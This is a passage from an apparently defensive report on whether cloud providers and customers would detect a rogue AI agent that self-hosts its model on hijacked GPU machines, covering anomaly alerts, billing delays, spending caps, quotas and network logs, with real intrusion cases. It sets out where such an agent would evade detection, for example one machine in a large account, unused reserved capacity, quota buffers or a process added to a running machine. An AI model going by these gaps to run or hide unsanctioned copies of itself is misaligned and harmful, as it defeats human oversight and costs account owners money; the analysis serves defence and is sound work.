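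Similarities between accounts revealed the campaign, but within affected accounts GuardDuty also flagged the unusual use of credentials and the machines' contact with mining addresses. A feature called Extended Threat Detection combined several signals into one critical alert about a group of compromised machines. AWS says this feature is on by default for all GuardDuty users.

AWS calls its detection "highly effective", but catching one campaign doesn't show how many others it missed. AWS also doesn't say how many accounts the intruders got into, how long the miners ran or what they cost the customers. In its post, AWS calls the campaign ongoing, while TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that it has since been addressed, so it's unclear whether the campaign is over.

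### What one agent would leave behind

Suppose a self-hosting agent had the same credentials and wanted to run one copy of its model. With either of the models in the earlier examples, it would need one machine instead of at least 280.

| Clue in the mining campaign | Would a single agent leave it? |
|---|---|
| Credentials in use from an unusual network and place | Probably |
| Requests that are unusual for the user | Probably, but fewer of them |
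| Trial launch requests | Possibly |
| GPU machines | Yes, one |
| Hundreds of machines within minutes | No |
| A known mining package and contact with mining addresses | No |
| Termination protection | Possibly, but ordinary customers use it too |
| A new user and a public function | Possibly |
| The same techniques in many accounts | Not if it uses only one |

The agent's login and first few requests could look much like the miners'. GuardDuty would have a reasonable chance of flagging them, since its anomaly alerts respond to individual requests as well as to series of them. But such an alert would usually be of low or medium severity, and the critical alert that combined the evidence in the mining campaign might never appear. According to AWS's list, that alert draws on network records, DNS lookups, malware scans and monitoring inside the machines, and much of what those sources detected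 in this campaign was mining. An agent could set off a different combined alert, for compromised credentials, without mining, because that alert uses control-plane logs alone. AWS doesn't specify how many unusual requests it takes.

Whether the one GPU machine stands out depends on the customer. At an accountancy firm that has never rented a GPU, it would be obvious to anyone who looked. At an AI company with 500 GPU machines, it would increase the total by only 0.2%, which is too little to trigger an alert based on scale.

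The loss of the last clue in the table matters because AWS's engineers have nothing to compare when a single agent runs in a single account. Microsoft relied on repetition too. In one case, a thief created GPU machines region by region over three hours, following the same pattern in several hijacked subscriptions, and Microsoft's analysts concluded that the pattern was unique to that thief. An agent that spread to many accounts using the same scripts would probably become easier to recognise too.

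An agent that launches a machine, then, is likely to do something unusual, but it is harder to distinguish that agent from customers who also do unusual things.

### Ninety real alarms and a thousand false ones

The following figures are invented, but they show why even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Imagine a provider with 1,000,000 accounts that use GPUs, of which intruders have hijacked 100. In a month, its detector flags 90% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

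100 × 90% = 90 real alarms

999,900 × 0.1% = about 1,000 false alarms

Only 90 of the 1,090 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. The detector flags only one in a thousand innocent accounts, but there are nearly 10,000 innocent accounts for every hijacked one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.009% while the detector still caught as many hijacked accounts.

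A false-alarm rate means little unless the provider also says how often it runs the test. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts every day, the provider would have about 30,000 false alarms in a 30-day month. When AWS introduced a newer set of anomaly alerts, it gave a relative figure instead, reporting that they had reduced the number of alerts about unusual account activity by more than 50% on average. If all the alarms removed were false, halving the total in the example would leave about 90 real alarms and 455 false ones, or one real alarm in six.

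Ordinary growth in AI pushes the other way. If the number of GPU accounts doubled and the number of hijacked ones stayed at 100, there would be about 2,000 false alarms for the same 90 real ones. (If hijackings doubled as well, the proportion would stay the same, but somebody would have twice as many alarms to check.)

Growth can also raise the false-alarm rate. In 2023, Microsoft listed a customer's first use of GPUs as a warning sign, but now it may only mean that the marketing department wants to try an open-weight model. The employee who launches the machine may never have launched one before, and may choose an unfamiliar region because GPUs are available there, which are two more of Microsoft's warning signs. If such projects doubled the false-alarm rate to 0.2% while the number of accounts also doubled, there would be about 4,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 45 would be real.

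Anomaly detectors compare new activity with a pattern that they keep updating. If a company launches GPU machines every week, those launches will soon stop triggering alerts. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes an intruder's launch easier to mistake for one of the company's own.

How much the ratio matters depends on who has to deal with the alerts. If the provider shut down every flagged account automatically, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 90 intruders, which no provider could keep doing for long. If each alert goes to the customer concerned, 1,090 customers in the example get one each and most get none. A customer who knows what its staff are doing can check an alert with a message or two. But customers may understandably stop reading the alerts once they learn that eleven out of twelve are false.

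### What a provider can't look at

A provider might be able to sort real alarms from false ones by looking inside the machines. Google's scanner shows that this is technically possible, but it can't read every machine. Google Cloud acknowledges that the scanner doesn't work on its Confidential VMs, which encrypt memory so that nobody outside the machine, including Google, can read it. These VMs appeal to organisations such as hospitals and banks that don't want to expose sensitive data to a cloud company. The scanner also can't read disks that customers encrypt with keys they supply or manage themselves.

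Encryption hides what a machine is doing, but not its existence. The control plane still logs who launched an encrypted machine and in which region, and the provider still meters it, so alerts that don't depend on the workload keep working. But scanning memory for signatures of mining code no longer works, so a Confidential VM running a miner is about as hard for Google to recognise as one running a language model.

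A provider that can read a machine's memory still has good reasons to read little of it. Google says its scanner analyses "only what is necessary to detect threats" and that automated systems process the data. Checking memory for the fingerprint of a known miner reveals almost nothing about an innocent customer. Telling an intruder's language model from a customer's would require reading much more. The programs and weights might be identical, so the provider would have to read the prompts and the model's answers. At a law firm or a hospital, these could include clients' secrets or patients' records.

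In the base-rate example, a provider that read the text on every flagged machine would read the confidential material of about 1,000 innocent customers to confirm 90 thefts. Some customers might agree to that in return for protection. Many would surely move to a provider that didn't do it, or to encrypted machines, where the scanner could read even less.

AWS notes that the intruders in the mining campaign exploited no flaw in AWS and acted within the part of the system for which the customer is responsible. That position is convenient for a provider, but the customer does have the relevant information, because it is entitled to look inside its own machines and can find out which of them it meant to have.

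### Combining signals and asking the owner

The strongest argument for the existing detectors is that nobody has to act on a single sign. Suppose the provider in the example checks its 1,090 flagged accounts for a second sign, such as a login from a network the user has never used before. Suppose also that 80% of the flagged hijacked accounts have it, but only 5% of the flagged innocent ones:

90 × 80% = 72 real alarms

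1,000 × 5% = 50 false alarms

Now more than half the alarms are real, but another 18 hijacked accounts go undetected. Extended Threat Detection works on roughly this principle, and so do the Microsoft alerts that give more weight to odd activity by a user whose login already looked risky.

The gain depends on how often innocent customers show both signs. A company that starts an AI project may hire a contractor, who logs in from a new place and launches the company's first GPU machine on the same day. If 20% of the flagged innocent accounts had an unfamiliar login, there would be 200 false alarms and 72 real ones. About a quarter of the alarms would then be real, which is still three times the earlier share.

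A customer can narrow the search much further by requiring every GPU machine to have a named owner who can say what it is for. Microsoft already recommends contacting the owner of a resource after an alert. If the owner expected the activity, the customer dismisses the alert. Otherwise, the customer treats the accounts and machines involved as compromised. With an up-to-date list of owners, this check takes minutes. The customer can also compare the list with the machines in its account at any time, and a machine that isn't on the list is suspicious even if no detector has flagged it.

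This check needs no information about what the machine is running, so it works equally well for a miner, a language model or an entirely new kind of program. It also works on encrypted machines. It handles growth in AI use better than anomaly detection does, because a company's new AI project can be unlike anything it has run before and still pass, as long as someone is named as responsible for it.

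The list has to be kept where the intruder can't edit it. In the AWS campaign, the stolen credentials had permissions close to an administrator's, which would probably be enough to change an ownership label inside the account. The owner also has to check each machine and reply. But the owner may have left the company, and a manager with 60 machines may say yes to all of them without checking.

An accurate list would make it hard for an agent to keep a machine it had launched. It would do little against an agent that added its model to a machine already on the list, because the owner would correctly confirm that the machine was theirs.

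## Would a billing alert catch it, and how soon?

A new machine in a hijacked account adds to the customer's bill, so a rise in spending could reveal the theft. A customer can set a budget and get an email when spending reaches a chosen percentage of it. Cost-anomaly detection compares spending with the account's history, so the customer doesn't have to choose an amount in advance. A spending cap stops usage when spending reaches a limit.

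All of these depend on billing data, which arrives later than the control plane's record of the launch. The providers document the following delays.

| Service | How soon it responds | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | Updates up to three times a day, usually 8–12 hours apart | Nothing, unless the customer has set up an action |
| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | About three checks a day, up to 24 hours after the usage | Nothing |
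| Azure budgets | Data after 8–24 hours, one check a day, email within an hour | Nothing, unless the customer has set up an action |
| Azure anomaly detection | One check a day, 36 hours after the day ends | Nothing |
| Google Cloud budget alerts | Actual costs usually appear within a day, sometimes later | Nothing, unless the customer has set up an action |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Within minutes for AI services | New usage of the capped service |

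### From usage to email

AWS warns that spending can pass a budget's threshold before the alert goes out. Customers can also ask for alerts about forecast spending, which should come sooner, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once in each budget period, so a customer with a monthly budget who overlooks the alert won't get it again until the next month.

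According to AWS (2025), its anomaly detection now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on previous days. It used to compare an unfinished calendar day with complete ones, which caused delays. Each alert breaks down the increase by service, account, region and type of usage, so a GPU machine in a region the customer never uses should be easy to spot. But AWS needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a service the customer has just started using. A company that has never rented a virtual machine could cover that gap by setting a very small budget for the service.

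By default, Azure budgets only send notifications, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, and the customer's machines keep running. Azure's anomaly detection is slower than AWS's. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* says that Azure waits for complete data on each day's usage before comparing it with a forecast based on the previous 60 days. The customer has to create the alert, and Azure sends the email only once, after checking that the alert's creator still has access. If that person has changed jobs, the emails may stop without anyone noticing.

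### One machine at $30 an hour

Suppose an agent launches one machine with eight GPUs, enough to run Mistral Large 4, and the machine costs $30 an hour. (The price is an assumption, since real prices vary by provider, region and contract.)

$30 × 24 = $720 a day

Suppose also that an alert goes off when a day's spending is more than 20% above normal. In an account that normally spends $2,000 a day, the threshold is $2,400. The agent raises spending to $2,720 and sets off the alert. In an account that normally spends $200,000 a day, the threshold is $240,000, and the agent raises spending to only $200,720. That alert would never go off, however long the agent stayed, because it would take 56 such machines to exceed the threshold.

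The largest account in which one machine could reach the threshold spends:

$720 ÷ 20% = $3,600 a day

The 70-billion-parameter model is harder to catch because it needs only one GPU. If that costs an eighth as much, the agent adds $90 a day. Even in the $2,000-a-day account, that is an increase of only 4.5%, which doesn't trigger the alert. Microsoft illustrates its anomaly detection with a subscription whose costs double from $100 to $200 a day, which is much easier to detect.

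Lowering the threshold to 0.3%, or $600, would catch the $720 machine in the $200,000 account. But spending in an account of that size probably varies by more than $600 from one day to the next, so the alert would constantly raise false alarms.

Monitoring parts of the spending separately works better, and AWS lets customers do this by service, account or labelled group of resources. If the company that spends $200,000 a day had 100 departments, each with its own account and spending $2,000 a day, the same machine would raise one department's spending by 36%. A large company can therefore have alerts as sensitive as a small one's, provided it has organised its accounts this way and someone in each department reads the alert emails.

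A monthly budget is much less sensitive to a machine that arrives partway through the month. The $2,000 account normally spends $60,000 in a 30-day month, so an alert at 20% above normal would go off at $72,000. With the agent there from the first day:

$72,000 ÷ $2,720 = 26.5 days

If the agent arrived 15 days into the month, the month's total would be only $70,800. The total would then reset to zero, and the agent could run for another 26.5 days before the alert went off. A forecast alert might shorten this delay considerably.

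### Adding the delay

Even with a daily comparison, the agent has to run for a while before it has added $400 to the $2,000 account:

$400 ÷ $30 = 13 hours 20 minutes

AWS could then take up to 24 hours to detect the increase, so the alert would come between about 13 and 37 hours after the launch. Azure compares whole days and waits another 36 hours, so its alert would come after about 49 to 73 hours, depending on how much of the first day was left at launch. Neither service uses a fixed 20% threshold, so these figures only show how the delays add up.

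The agent could generate 6.7 million tokens in 37 hours at 50 tokens a second. By then the customer would owe $1,120 for the machine, and somebody would still have to read the alert email and act on it.

A billing alert can arrive after an intruder has already spent thousands of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a theft from Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia with a budget of A$10. Overnight, someone sent more than 60,000 requests through a program he had published months earlier, which passed them to Google's Gemini models at his expense. By the time he got the budget alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card. It charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff. Google had also automatically raised his account's spending limit during the theft. It seems to have since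 waived the charges.

A Reddit user in Japan told Davies about a $44,000 bill that grew to $128,000 after they had paused the service. TechRadar reports that another developer revoked a stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but $15,400 in charges had already built up because of the reporting lag. Some charges that appear after the customer acts may be for earlier use, so a growing bill doesn't necessarily mean the thief still has access.

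These thefts all involved hosted models. A single machine at $30 an hour would cost the customer far less during the same delay, but the agent would get just as much extra time.

### What a spending cap would stop

Google announced spend caps in July 2026, and for AI services they take effect within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). They are faster than ordinary budget alerts because they use estimated costs. But Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services: the Gemini API (the service through which programs use Google's models), the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. A cap could have limited Davies's bill, and it could stop an agent that ran on Cloud Run, which runs customers' own programs. It would not stop an agent on an ordinary virtual machine,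 because those are not eligible. Google's new early anomaly alerts cover the same four services.

A Google Cloud customer can set up a program that disconnects a project from billing when its spending reaches the budget. According to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, this shuts down every service in the project, including the free ones, and the project may still go over budget because the budget notification arrives late.

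AWS is introducing a monthly spending limit that covers virtual machines. When a project reaches its limit, AWS stops all of the project's resources. Optional controls can block new machines about seven days before the project would reach its limit, and shut down the most expensive machines about four days before. In a small project, an agent's GPU machine could easily be one of the most expensive.

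Another optional control pauses idle machines, but it probably wouldn't pause the agent's. AWS counts a GPU machine as idle only if, among other things, it has used less than 5% of its GPU memory over the past 14 days. The model's weights would take up much more than that, even while the agent was waiting.

So far, only a limited number of customers can use these spending limits, each on up to ten projects. AWS designed them for experiments and learning, and says they suit production systems only where a brief pause is acceptable. A company would probably hesitate to put its online shop under a limit that could take it offline on a busy day.

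AWS customers can also attach actions to an ordinary budget. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, these can change permissions, for example to prevent new launches, or stop specific machines, either automatically or after someone approves. Preventing new launches doesn't stop machines that are already running. If a stopped machine belongs to an auto-scaling group, the group will replace it unless a second action removes the permission needed to do so. The miners in the November 2025 campaign used such groups, so the second action would have mattered there.

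Azure has a hard spending limit for subscriptions that come with free credit, and it is on by default for new customers. Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* describes a free account with $200 of credit, which would pay for less than seven hours of the $30-an-hour machine. Customers who pay as they go or have a commitment plan can't use this limit, which leaves out most businesses whose accounts would be worth hijacking. These customers can have a budget trigger an automatic response, but they have to set it up themselves.

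An intruder with broad permissions might be able to change a budget or its alerts. AWS lets a company's central management account keep a budget for each of its other accounts, and those accounts can't see the budget unless they are given access. This would make it harder for an intruder in one department's account to interfere with the alert.

### Three weeks at METR

Large thefts can go unnoticed when nobody gets a bill. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how this happened to it in March 2026.

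A METR researcher was using AI agents on a personal machine rented from AWS. The machine held an API key (a password that programs use to reach a company's models) for METR's general account. The researcher meant to require a login for access from the internet, but the software, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check and left the machine open to anyone for several days.

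METR suspects that the attacker found it by looking through newly registered websites. The attacker got one of the agents to reveal the API key, and also set up lasting access to the machine. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

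1. Its staff were used to experiments that consumed huge numbers of tokens. They also saw many errors about usage limits, and many of these errors didn't reflect high usage.
2. Its internal usage dashboard didn't show all users the data on requests that had run into those limits.
3. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time there was no way to put a spending limit on a key like this one.

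METR eventually recognised that the large increase in usage wasn't part of an evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's machine. It removed the researcher's access, stopped the machine and replaced the credentials on it. It also told the AI company and had outside security consultants check its findings. METR believes the attacker got no sensitive information.

The attacker used a hosted model, so METR's case is not an example of self-hosting. But its first and third reasons would apply just as well to a research laboratory that rents hundreds of GPU machines with donated credits. The amounts also suggest how easily such a laboratory could overlook an agent:

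$600,000 ÷ 21 days = about $29,000 a day

That is about 40 times what the agent's machine would cost. METR took three weeks to catch the larger amount, even though it studies AI agents.

METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and started monitoring them for unusual use. It has also worked to remove meaningless alerts, which should help with the first problem.

### Would an agent cause a spike?

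In other thefts of model access, costs rose much faster. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's Mandiant investigators saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some of their 2026 cases, and totals of up to $1 million before the thieves lost access. Google contrasts these spikes with cryptojacking, which it says uses up resources gradually. Help Net Security describes a supplier to a resale service who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

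A reseller has good reason to use a stolen key as heavily as possible, since it has many customers and the key may stop working at any moment. Hosted models are billed by the token, so the bill grows with every request, while a rented machine usually costs the same each hour however heavily it is used. The supplier ran up about $120,000 an hour, or about 4,000 times the hourly price of the agent's machine.

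An agent that only wanted to keep running would therefore add a steady $720 a day to the bill from its first full day. It would need 139 machines to cost its victim $100,000 a day. It might want that many if it had a lot of parallel work or wanted spare copies of itself, and anomaly detection would then have a much better chance of catching it. But running one copy doesn't require that many machines, and none of these cases shows how an agent would choose.

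If the agent's first day doesn't stand out, its cost becomes part of the history that later days are compared with. On Azure, which uses 60 days of history, shutting the machine down after two months would look more unusual than leaving it on.

### Use that adds nothing to the bill

In the examples so far, the customer pays for each extra hour. But many customers have already paid for capacity, or use capacity that someone else is paying for.

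*Reserved capacity* is computing power that a customer has committed to pay for, usually at a discount, whether or not it gets used. If a company has reserved ten GPU machines and is using seven, an agent that launches an eighth may add nothing to the bill. One type of AWS alert warns customers when they use too little of their reserved capacity, so an agent's extra usage would make that alert less likely to go off. The company may notice only when it needs all ten machines itself and has to pay full price for an extra one.

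Credits can hide new usage too. AWS customers can choose whether a budget subtracts credits, and if it does, the total may stay at zero while the credits run down. Google's spend caps avoid this problem by using costs before credits, but they don't cover virtual machines. According to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*, Azure's cost figures also leave out services that Microsoft provides without billing for them.

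Customers with reserved capacity or credits can track usage instead of spending. AWS offers usage budgets as well as cost budgets, and a usage budget counts hours on a GPU machine even when they cost nothing extra. A laboratory with donated credits could set an alert for machine-hours, although it would still have to decide how many are normal.

Hijacked *spare capacity on running machines* is the hardest case for billing alerts to catch. An added process doesn't change the cost or the number of machine-hours, so a usage budget wouldn't catch it either. The bill might rise if the customer's system automatically adds machines when the existing ones are busy.

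## Do quotas keep it from getting GPUs?

A quota applies before a machine starts, whereas a billing alert comes after it has been running for hours. *Amazon EC2 service quotas* explains that a launch on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, fails if it would take the account over its quota. The same limit applies to a miner, a self-hosting agent and the account's real owner. The provider only has to compare two numbers, so it doesn't need to recognise an intruder or know what the machine is for.

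### What a new account can launch

AWS sets this quota in vCPUs, or virtual processors, even for GPU machines. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the two main GPU families, G and P, and for machines with AWS's own AI chips. A guide from TU Delft, a Dutch university, also shows a G quota of zero. An intruder who hijacked an account with these defaults couldn't launch a GPU machine until AWS raised the quota.

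AWS's default quotas used to be looser. An older Cloudsoft guide, *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits*, lists 128 vCPUs for each of the GPU families and 1,152 for standard machines. Cloudsoft recommended limits as a precaution against someone breaking into an account to mine cryptocurrency. Google Cloud and Azure set their own GPU quotas.

AWS also sets quotas separately for each region. A company that has GPU machines in Frankfurt still has the default quota in São Paulo unless it has asked for more there. The quota applies even in regions where the customer hasn't turned on GuardDuty.

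### Which models fit

Once an account has some GPU quota, whether it is enough depends on the size of the model. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 68 GB of memory with a long text in its cache, while Mistral Large 4 needs 525 GB for its weights alone. The table uses vCPU counts for three sizes of P-family machine from AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*.

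| Quota for P machines | Machine it allows | GPU memory | 70-billion-parameter model | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 vCPUs | None | None | No | No |
| 16 vCPUs | One H100 GPU | 80 GB | Fits | No |
| 96 vCPUs | Eight A100 GPUs of 40 GB or 80 GB each | 320 GB or 640 GB | Fits | Fits only with the 80 GB GPUs |
| 192 vCPUs | Eight B200 GPUs | About 1,500 GB | Fits | Fits |

With fewer than 96 vCPUs, an agent could launch at most five of the single-GPU machines. Together they would have 400 GB of GPU memory, not enough to hold Mistral Large 4's weights. A quota of at least 16 but fewer than 96 vCPUs is therefore enough to run the smaller model but not the large one. The G family has its own quota, and AWS's example there is a machine with only 4 vCPUs. Its T4 GPU has 16 GB of memory, which is too little for either model but enough for a much smaller one.

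A quota also caps the size of a theft. With 192 vCPUs, an agent could launch at most two machines with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs each, with each machine running a copy of the large model, or twelve single-GPU machines in that region. Account limits also held back some of the miners of November 2025. But the quota doesn't limit how long a machine runs, so one that fits within it can run until somebody shuts it down.

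### How a quota goes up

A customer can request a higher quota in AWS's Service Quotas console, or a program can request it through the API. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* explains that AWS often approves smaller increases automatically, while support staff may have to process larger ones. Staff can refuse a request or grant only part of it, and an approved increase can take several days, according to AWS guidance quoted in Classmethod's *Service Quotas の申請後、処理 ~ 完了するまでの期間を教えてください* (2024). TU Delft's guide says the wait for GPU machines is usually less than one working day.

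Quotas can also rise without anyone asking. AWS increases EC2 quotas automatically as a customer's usage grows. In November 2025, it announced an automatic adjustment option for many of its services, though not for every quota (AWS, 2025). If a customer turns it on, AWS submits a request on the customer's behalf when usage passes 80% of a quota, according to *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. No person reviews these requests, and AWS says it may apply stricter criteria to them than to manual ones.

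Automatic quota increases shouldn't help an intruder much in an account that has never used a GPU, because there is no GPU usage to base them on. In an account that already runs GPU machines, the intruder's machine also counts as usage, so the theft could help raise the limit. Jesse Davies's spending limit rose in a similar way. According to Multiplayer.it's *Google Cloud*, Google raised it from $2,000 to somewhere between $20,000 and $100,000 when the charges from the theft passed $1,000.

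Human review is a better safeguard, but the reviewer sees a request from a real customer's account, perhaps one with years of paid bills. The reviewer can ask what the GPUs are for, but Charles Parks had an answer ready when providers asked about his usage, and a language model could write a believable paragraph about a new research project in seconds.

Raising a quota is still harder than turning on a disabled service. Help Net Security reports that in several of the thefts Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2026, the victim's AI services were off when the intruders got in, and the intruders used stolen keys to turn them on. They needed no one else's approval to do this, but a quota increase needs the provider's approval, even if a program gives it.

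### A request that leaves a record

Asking for more quota creates evidence, because AWS logs every request to Service Quotas in CloudTrail, its log of control-plane activity. In Classmethod's test, described in *AWS の Service Quotas からの申請時に実行されるアクションを確認してみた*, the log identified the user who made the request. According to AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange*, the record of a request also shows whether a user or automatic management created it.

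A request for a higher quota is probably a better clue than the launch of a GPU machine. A company may launch GPU machines every day but request a higher quota only a few times a year, so someone could realistically check each request with the person named in the log. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) recommends that firms managing other companies' cloud accounts review automated quota requests.

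The review has to happen quickly to be much use. If AWS approves a small increase automatically, the agent may have its machine before anyone reads the log. Classmethod points out that a customer can avoid this by limiting who has permission to request increases. An intruder with near-administrator permissions might be able to restore that permission, but the log would record that request too.

### The intrusion of April 2026

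Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed in September that an intruder had made such a request that April. A developer had accidentally exposed an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the intruder used it to get into the victim's Google Cloud environment.

According to ITmedia, which gives the fullest account, the intruder then turned on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, and set up containers for LiteLLM, which routes requests to AI models, and Manus, an AI agent. They changed the firewall to reach these programs from outside. They also created a service account (an account for programs rather than people) with editing permissions and exported its keys to get back in later. Then they used Google's Cloud Quotas API, which lets programs manage quotas, to request more NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs. They launched several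 machines with 48 vCPUs each and kept them running at the victim's expense.

The press accounts don't report whether Google approved the quota request, automatically or otherwise. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports only that the intruder "sought higher quotas". According to *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), the intruder did get GPU machines, so either the request succeeded, at least in part, or the account already had some GPU quota. Investigators evidently learned about the request at some point, but the accounts don't report how the intrusion was discovered, and there is no sign that the request led to its discovery.

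The April intruder used at least one hosted service, so the case isn't pure self-hosting. SiliconANGLE mentions a closer case, in which Google suspects that a China-linked group put open-weight models inside hijacked cloud environments. That would have kept the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models. SiliconANGLE doesn't say what machines the group used or whether it needed a higher quota.

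### When the provider has no GPUs left

A quota allows a customer to request a machine, but the provider may not have one free. Brucato and Clark (2026) report in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* that an intruder had a request fail for this reason on 28 November 2025. The intruder had found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator permissions in less than ten minutes. Brucato and Clark think a language model was helping, partly because the intruder tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers and used code that referred to a nonexistent GitHub page.

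The intruder tried five times to launch a P5 machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, and each attempt failed with the error "Insufficient capacity". They then tried an older type with eight 40 GB GPUs, at $32.77 an hour, and it started. They shut it down five minutes later, for unclear reasons, after using less than $3 worth of computing.

For an agent, the difference between those two machines could matter a great deal. The first has 640 GB of GPU memory and could hold Mistral Large 4. The second has 320 GB and couldn't, though it would have plenty of room for the 70-billion-parameter model. (The intruder's own script was for training a model, so they may not have planned to run either.)

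The quota evidently didn't stop this intruder. The machine that started uses 96 vCPUs of the P family's quota. That quota is now zero by default, so the account must have had a much higher limit. Brucato and Clark also found signs that the victim was actively using AI.

Scarcity is an unreliable defence because it depends on what other customers are renting. It varies between regions and over time, and honest customers get the same error message when GPUs run out. An agent that needs one GPU will probably find it sooner than an agent that needs eight in the same machine. The shortage may also ease as providers build more data centres.

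A customer can set a more dependable limit. Brucato and Clark recommend a policy, available from AWS, that blocks unapproved machine types across all of a customer's accounts. For example, the customer could allow GPU machines only in its research department's account. This works best if the intruder can't reach the central management account that controls such policies. In the November intrusion, the intruder tried to enter that account through a standard administrator role, but the role didn't exist there.

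### What throttling stops

Hosted models have a related defence, the rate limit, which restricts how many requests a customer can send in a given time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that shows one in use. An intruder with a stolen long-term access key tried to use AI models in the victim's cloud account and got error messages, including one because the customer hadn't completed a required form describing what it wanted the models for. The intruder obtained a session with administrator permissions, probably logged in to the cloud console, and submitted the form.

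The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,600 a second, before the rate limit took effect. After that, only a few requests appeared in the log. CrowdStrike believes most of the traffic came from the intruder's own customers, because the requests varied widely in length and used many different models.

The form's question about purpose didn't stop the thief. The rate limit, which applied whatever the purpose, did restrict the theft, although two minutes was enough for a lot of use. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports Google's description of another thief who found a way to keep going despite rate limits.

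Rate limits on hosted models would not restrict a self-hosting agent's inference, since its requests never go to a hosted service. The (stolen) machine it runs on determines how fast it can generate output. Even if the agent did use a hosted model, a limit that let through 1,600 requests a second for two minutes would hardly affect a single agent that asked for its next step every few seconds. Rate limits are much better suited to stopping a reseller with hundreds of customers.

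### Accounts that already have GPUs

Quotas make honest customers wait, and a researcher who needs a first GPU machine on Friday afternoon may not get it until Monday. Jamison (2026) calls the process of requesting a quota increase "complex and error-prone" in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, a set of AI instructions published on AWS's site for start-ups. Customers have to work out how many vCPUs each kind of machine needs, and there are separate quotas for machines at the ordinary price, spare machines at a discount and blocks of capacity.

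One way to avoid repeated requests is to ask for more than is needed at the moment. AWS recommends adding 10–30% to planned use. Suppose a company runs five eight-GPU machines with 192 vCPUs each, and adds a buffer of 20%:

5 × 192 = 960 vCPUs in use

960 × 20% = 192 vCPUs to spare

The buffer is exactly enough for a sixth machine, so an agent with stolen credentials could run Mistral Large 4 on it without making a quota request that someone might review. Only the launch would appear in the log. A company with 100 such machines and the same percentage buffer would have room for 20 more.

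Quotas do little to protect these accounts because they are already approved for GPUs. An extra GPU machine also looks most normal to an anomaly detector in these accounts and adds the smallest percentage to the bill. If the agent needed a higher quota, a request for more GPUs from an AI company would seem ordinary.

A smaller buffer would help. If the company's quota were 960 vCPUs and all five machines were running, a sixth would fail to launch. If one of the five were off, the agent could take its place, but the company would get an error when it tried to restart its own machine, which would give somebody a good reason to look at what was running. However, the company would have to ask AWS for a higher quota every time it wanted to grow, and a sudden rise in its own customers' demand could leave it short of machines.

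Quota alerts offer a compromise. AWS can notify customers when they reach 80% or 95% of a quota, usually within an hour, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*. EC2 customers can also set their own alarms. At the company with five machines and room for six, an agent that launched a sixth of the same kind would raise usage from 83% to 100% and trigger the 95% alert, probably many hours before a billing alert arrived. At the company with 100 machines and room for 120, one more would raise usage from 83.3% to 84.2%, which crosses neither threshold. Customers who have turned on automatic adjustment may get a higher quota instead of an early warning, so a company worried about theft might prefer notices only.

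An agent that adds its model to a GPU machine that is already running avoids the quota. AWS counted that machine's vCPUs when it started, and the count doesn't change with the number of programs using them.

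## Would network monitoring see it?

A process added to a machine may escape both billing alerts and quotas, but the machine still has a network connection. The network's operator can monitor outbound traffic however the agent got in, both in the cloud and on a company's own premises.

### What the records contain and what a firewall can block

A typical connection record gives the time, the addresses at both ends, the port (a number that indicates the kind of service) and the amount of data sent each way. A separate log lists DNS lookups. Amazon GuardDuty uses both. Together, the two logs could show, for example, that a web server looked up a software-update site at 3 a.m., connected to it for 40 seconds and downloaded 200 MB.

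They rarely show the content, because most traffic is encrypted, and they don't show which program opened the connection. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how companies might find AI agents that their staff run without approval, point out that an approved program and an unapproved script look the same on the network if they call the same service. Even the destination can be unclear. Unrelated websites may share a content-delivery network, which distributes pages for many companies, and a new standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides a site's name in the opening messages of a connection. (The name may still appear in the DNS log.)

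A firewall can also block connections, using a blocklist or an allowlist. A blocklist stops connections to destinations known to be harmful and lets everything else through. An allowlist permits connections only to the destinations a machine needs. It therefore blocks a mining pool that opened this morning even if nobody has identified it, while a blocklist won't stop the pool until someone adds it. The allowlist takes more work, because someone has to find out what each machine needs and keep the list up to date.

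### The miner on an AI gateway

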